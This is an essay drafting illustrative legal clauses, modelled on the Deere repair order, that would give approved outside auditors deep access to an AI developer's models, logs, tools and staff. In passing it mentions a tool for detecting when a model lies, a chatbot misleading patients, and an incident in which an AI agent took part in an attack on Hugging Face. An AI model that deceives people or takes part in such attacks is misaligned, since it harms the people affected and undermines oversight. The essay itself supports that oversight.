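The clauses below are an illustration for an imagined developer with 200 research staff. They adapt the order that Deere, the FTC and five states filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. An "approved auditor" is one whom a public body has vetted, much as registries vet locksmiths, so the developer doesn't choose its own auditors.

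> **Functions (illustration).** The developer shall let approved auditors do the following on its servers for every model it has released or uses internally:
>
> - query the model with and without its filters, and read its raw reasoning
> - see word probabilities, activations and gradients
> - train a separate copy on their own data
> - run the developer's interpretability tools or their own
> - search logs of training, testing and internal use
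> - read full internal test reports
> - query a preserved copy of any model involved in an incident
>
> The developer shall also provide any other function an auditor needs to check a public claim about the model's safety.

A list of functions would also work well in an order for an AI developer. Deere's appendix describes what a person must be able to do, such as view a code or reprogram a control unit, so Deere can't avoid the duty by renaming a product. Charnock and colleagues' access levels supply much of the AI list, though they describe the highest level as beyond the current state of the art for outside evaluators. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. It does such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

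A list also prevents a developer from relying on a flattering percentage. The Cato Institute, which is critical of repair laws, cites a Deere executive who said in 2021 that customers could already do 98 percent of repairs and that the other 2 percent involved software. An AI developer might likewise say that outsiders can run 98 percent of its tests through a customer account, but the other 2 percent could be the tests that need activations or an unreleased model.

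Deere's catch-all provision covers any function without which a machine won't work to "factory specifications". It can't be applied directly to a language model, which has no specification for what each weight should be. The illustration therefore uses the developer's public safety claims as the standard. A developer could weaken that standard by claiming less, so the named functions have to be covered whatever it claims.

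The order could also set different conditions for different material. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends ordinary company access for low-risk information about a company's structure, and a supervised clean room with limits on time and queries for technical secrets. Apollo Research accepted a limit of this sort when it read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The order would have to set the limits, because a developer free to choose them might make a listed function useless.

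### The yardstick

The central clause of Deere's order requires access equivalent to what its dealers have. An AI developer has no dealers and doesn't share its best tools with outsiders, so the clause needs a different standard. An AI version of the order must also drop Deere's exemption for information that stays inside the company.

Customers' access would be a poor benchmark for auditors' access, because most customers see only outputs. A better benchmark would be the access of auditors the developer already hosts, and a rule could entitle every approved auditor to whatever the most favored one gets. But the developer could then limit everyone's access by giving no auditor very much. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, as far as they knew, outside access had gone little further than querying models, reading their reasoning and some documents, conducting one staff interview,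 and receiving private assurances from the company. A rule based on other auditors' access might have kept access at that level.

That leaves the developer's own staff. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes.

> **Yardstick (illustration).** The developer shall provide access equivalent to what it then gives any employee whose work it relies on to assess a model's risks. If no employee has access to a listed function, the developer shall build that function within 90 days.

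The clause has to specify which staff it means, because one engineer may be able to read activations while another sees only a summary of test results. If it named the "risk assessment team", a developer could move sensitive work to a team with another name, so the illustration identifies staff by their work instead of their job title. Auditors also need to know what those employees can access, and the highest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels includes the company's internal access rules.

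The word "then" is riskier here than in Deere's order. Deere has a commercial reason to keep its dealers well equipped, since they sell its parts. But an AI developer that wanted to keep auditors out could reduce its own risk assessors' access, and might lose little money. The 90-day rule prevents this only for the listed functions.

Some of what employees can read should remain restricted, especially customers' conversations. This changes the yardstick's exceptions but not the yardstick itself.

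### New tools

Deere must release a new repair tool once more than 50 percent of its US dealer locations have it. If the same rule applied to the imagined developer's 200 research staff, the developer would have to release a new tool once 101 of them had access to it.

Suppose 12 interpretability researchers build a tool that detects when a model is lying. They are 6 percent of the staff, so the developer could use the tool for years without releasing it. A useful repair tool will eventually reach most dealers because they all do much the same job, but researchers specialize, so the most revealing tools may never reach half of them.

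The developer could also lower the share by reclassifying employees. If 101 of 200 research staff had the tool, adding ten engineers without it to the research staff would reduce the share to 101 out of 210, or 48 percent. AI agents make a headcount even less informative. If only six of the 200 had the tool but directed thousands of agents that used it all day, the share would be 3 percent.

> **New tools (illustration).** The developer shall give approved auditors a new tool when more than half of the employees who assess risks can use it, or when the developer relies on the tool's results in a risk assessment or a decision to release a model, whichever comes first.

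If 16 of the 200 staff assess risks, the threshold falls from 101 people to nine. But perhaps only four of the 12 interpretability researchers are among those 16, so the headcount still wouldn't require a release. The second condition would require one as soon as the company cited the lie detector as evidence that a model was safe.

Ferguson defended Deere's threshold by arguing that a widely used tool is past the trial stage. The same reasoning applies to AI, because an experimental interpretability tool can lead an auditor to investigate faults that don't exist. But a developer that bases a release decision on a tool has already decided that the tool works well enough.

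### Time

Deere's order has no clause on how long access lasts, because a repairer who pays for the software can keep using it. Auditors' access usually ends on an agreed date, so the AI version needs such a clause.

OpenAI gave METR's three investigators six days on its premises. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each of which records one run of an agent, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The arithmetic is:

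3 people × 6 days = 18 person-days

1,300 transcripts ÷ 18 person-days ≈ 72 transcripts per person per day

In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than seven minutes for each transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens are roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The average understates how rushed the schedule was. OpenAI supplied about 1,000 of the transcripts only for the last two days, when the three investigators would have had to read about 170 each per day, spending less than three minutes per transcript.

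They could instead have read a sample. At an hour per transcript, 18 person-days is enough for 144 of them. If 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contained some rare and serious behavior, a random sample of 144 would miss all 13 about 22 percent of the time:

(1 − 144 ÷ 1,300)¹³ ≈ 0.22

Spending an hour on every transcript would take three people 54 working days. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors.

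> **Time (illustration).** An audit shall last at least 20 business days, and longer in proportion to the volume of records. The period starts when the auditor has received the requested records.

The 20 days match the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lower two levels. That gives three people with 1,300 transcripts about 22 minutes per transcript, which is still short, so the clause also has to lengthen the audit as the records grow. The period starts on delivery so that a developer can't use up an auditor's time by sending the records late.

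### Price

Deere may charge "fair and reasonable" prices, which depend on seven factors. One is what dealers pay for similar items. This has no AI equivalent, because a developer's employees, the closest counterpart to dealers, pay nothing for their tools. Another is what other manufacturers charge. For leading AI evaluators that may be zero, since METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided it with access and tokens. Two other factors, the cost of supplying the item and the user's ability to pay, still make sense for AI.

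But they conflict badly here, because running a large model is expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits during its six days at OpenAI. At the same daily rate, a 20-day audit would use about $1.3 million in credits. The developer's actual cost is probably lower, but few university groups could pay even half of the $1.3 million.

> **Price (illustration).** The developer shall provide access and computing free of charge, up to an amount that the public body sets before the audit begins. The developer shall not pay the auditor or make the computing depend on the findings.

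If a developer can decline to offer free computing next time, the auditor still depends on the developer. A fixed entitlement removes most of the pressure this puts on the auditor. It would cost a large developer little, but a small company with one model might need to provide less computing or receive a public subsidy.

### Publication

Deere's order doesn't regulate what repairers may publish, and it didn't need to, because the farmer wants a working tractor. An auditor produces findings, so a developer that controls publication can make even complete access worthless to the public.

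> **Publication (illustration).** The auditor shall decide what to publish. Within 14 days of receiving a draft, the developer may request redactions to protect trade secrets, security or personal data, and shall give a reason for each. An outside reviewer who has read the full draft shall rule on each request. Each redaction shall lapse after six months unless the reviewer renews it.

After its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. It had also tried not to invite noticeable comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities. An auditor with a legal right to return could make those comparisons, which would probably help customers choose between models.

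Six months is a guess. It may be too short for a weakness that attackers could still exploit and too long for a training technique that competitors have already copied, so the reviewer should be able to set a different period.

### Reports and inspection

Deere's reporting clause needs only modest changes to fit an AI developer. Deere can't simply assert that it has complied, and its chief executive or another authorized officer must verify each report under penalty of perjury. An AI developer could report the same way on every request from an auditor, including how long it took to respond and why it refused any request.

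Officials would find it harder to notice a tool withheld by an AI developer than one withheld by Deere. Deere supplies its tools to hundreds of independently owned dealer locations, so a farmer or a rival toolmaker has a fair chance of hearing about one that it withholds. An AI developer's internal tools may be known only to a few employees who have signed confidentiality agreements.

> **Reports (illustration).** Every 60 days the developer shall list the auditors' requests, its responses, and every tool, released or not, that it used to assess a model's risks. It shall not penalize an employee who tells the public body about an omission.

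The inspection clause carries over almost word for word, but two details would cause problems. Officials may "inspect and copy" all of Deere's records that relate to compliance. A model's weights are a file on the developer's computers, so the AI version should state that inspectors may not copy them. It should also address the five days' notice that Deere gets, which is harmless when the question is whether it sold a tool to farmers. The Hugging Face investigation focused mostly on one week, July 7 to 13. In five days, a developer could delete the logs of an incident like that one or retrain the model.

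> **Inspection (illustration).** On five days' notice, officials may examine the developer's facilities and records and interview its employees. Each employee may choose whether the company's lawyers attend the interview. Officials shall not copy weights. As soon as the developer learns of an incident, it shall preserve the logs and models involved.

### Differences that redrafting cannot fix

Deere's order gives rights to anyone who owns or leases a machine, and it lets Deere require an independent repairer to have that person's consent. A ChatGPT user neither owns nor leases the model. OpenAI owns it, so a consent clause copied from Deere's order would give OpenAI a veto over independent access. The farmer's argument that people should be able to fix what they have bought therefore can't justify access to a hosted model.

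The argument from pollution still applies, however. Congress made carmakers share emissions information partly because exhaust harms people who don't own the car. An AI model can also harm people who have never used it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. A law could require access for the same reason, but for approved auditors instead of users.

The monopoly theory is also largely unusable because AI developers don't generally compete with their auditors. A company that sells tools for analyzing models might have a better antitrust claim, but only for access that helped it compete. Deere's order also requires the judge to interpret its terms so as to restore competition, which wouldn't help decide whether an auditor needs activations. The FTC therefore couldn't bring the same case against an AI developer. Deere's order remains useful as a model for drafting, but legislators would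 have to create the duty to provide access.

The risk to the weights is easier to handle, because all of the functions in the illustration run on the developer's servers. An order requiring the developer to give auditors copies of the weights would be indefensible for the most capable proprietary models, since nobody can recall a copied file. This risk weakens the comparison with repair only in that auditors would use the tool on the developer's servers, whereas a mechanic is handed it.

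A repair order can't make an AI developer share knowledge it doesn't have, however the order is redrafted. The case against Deere assumed that the company had the knowledge independent repairers lacked. Deere's engineers know what a trouble code means, so a repairer can use the explanation that an order makes them share. An AI developer often can't explain why its model gave a particular answer. Its staff may have better tools than outsiders and years of experience with the model, and an order can make the company share the tools and let auditors talk to the staff. But even with the same access as the employees, an auditor often couldn't explain the answer either.

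Auditors may still find faults the staff have missed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that outside researchers and users often observe behavior that doesn't appear in controlled tests. If the order lets auditors run their own tools, a researcher who has watched a chatbot mislead patients could look for the cause with a tool the developer never thought to build.
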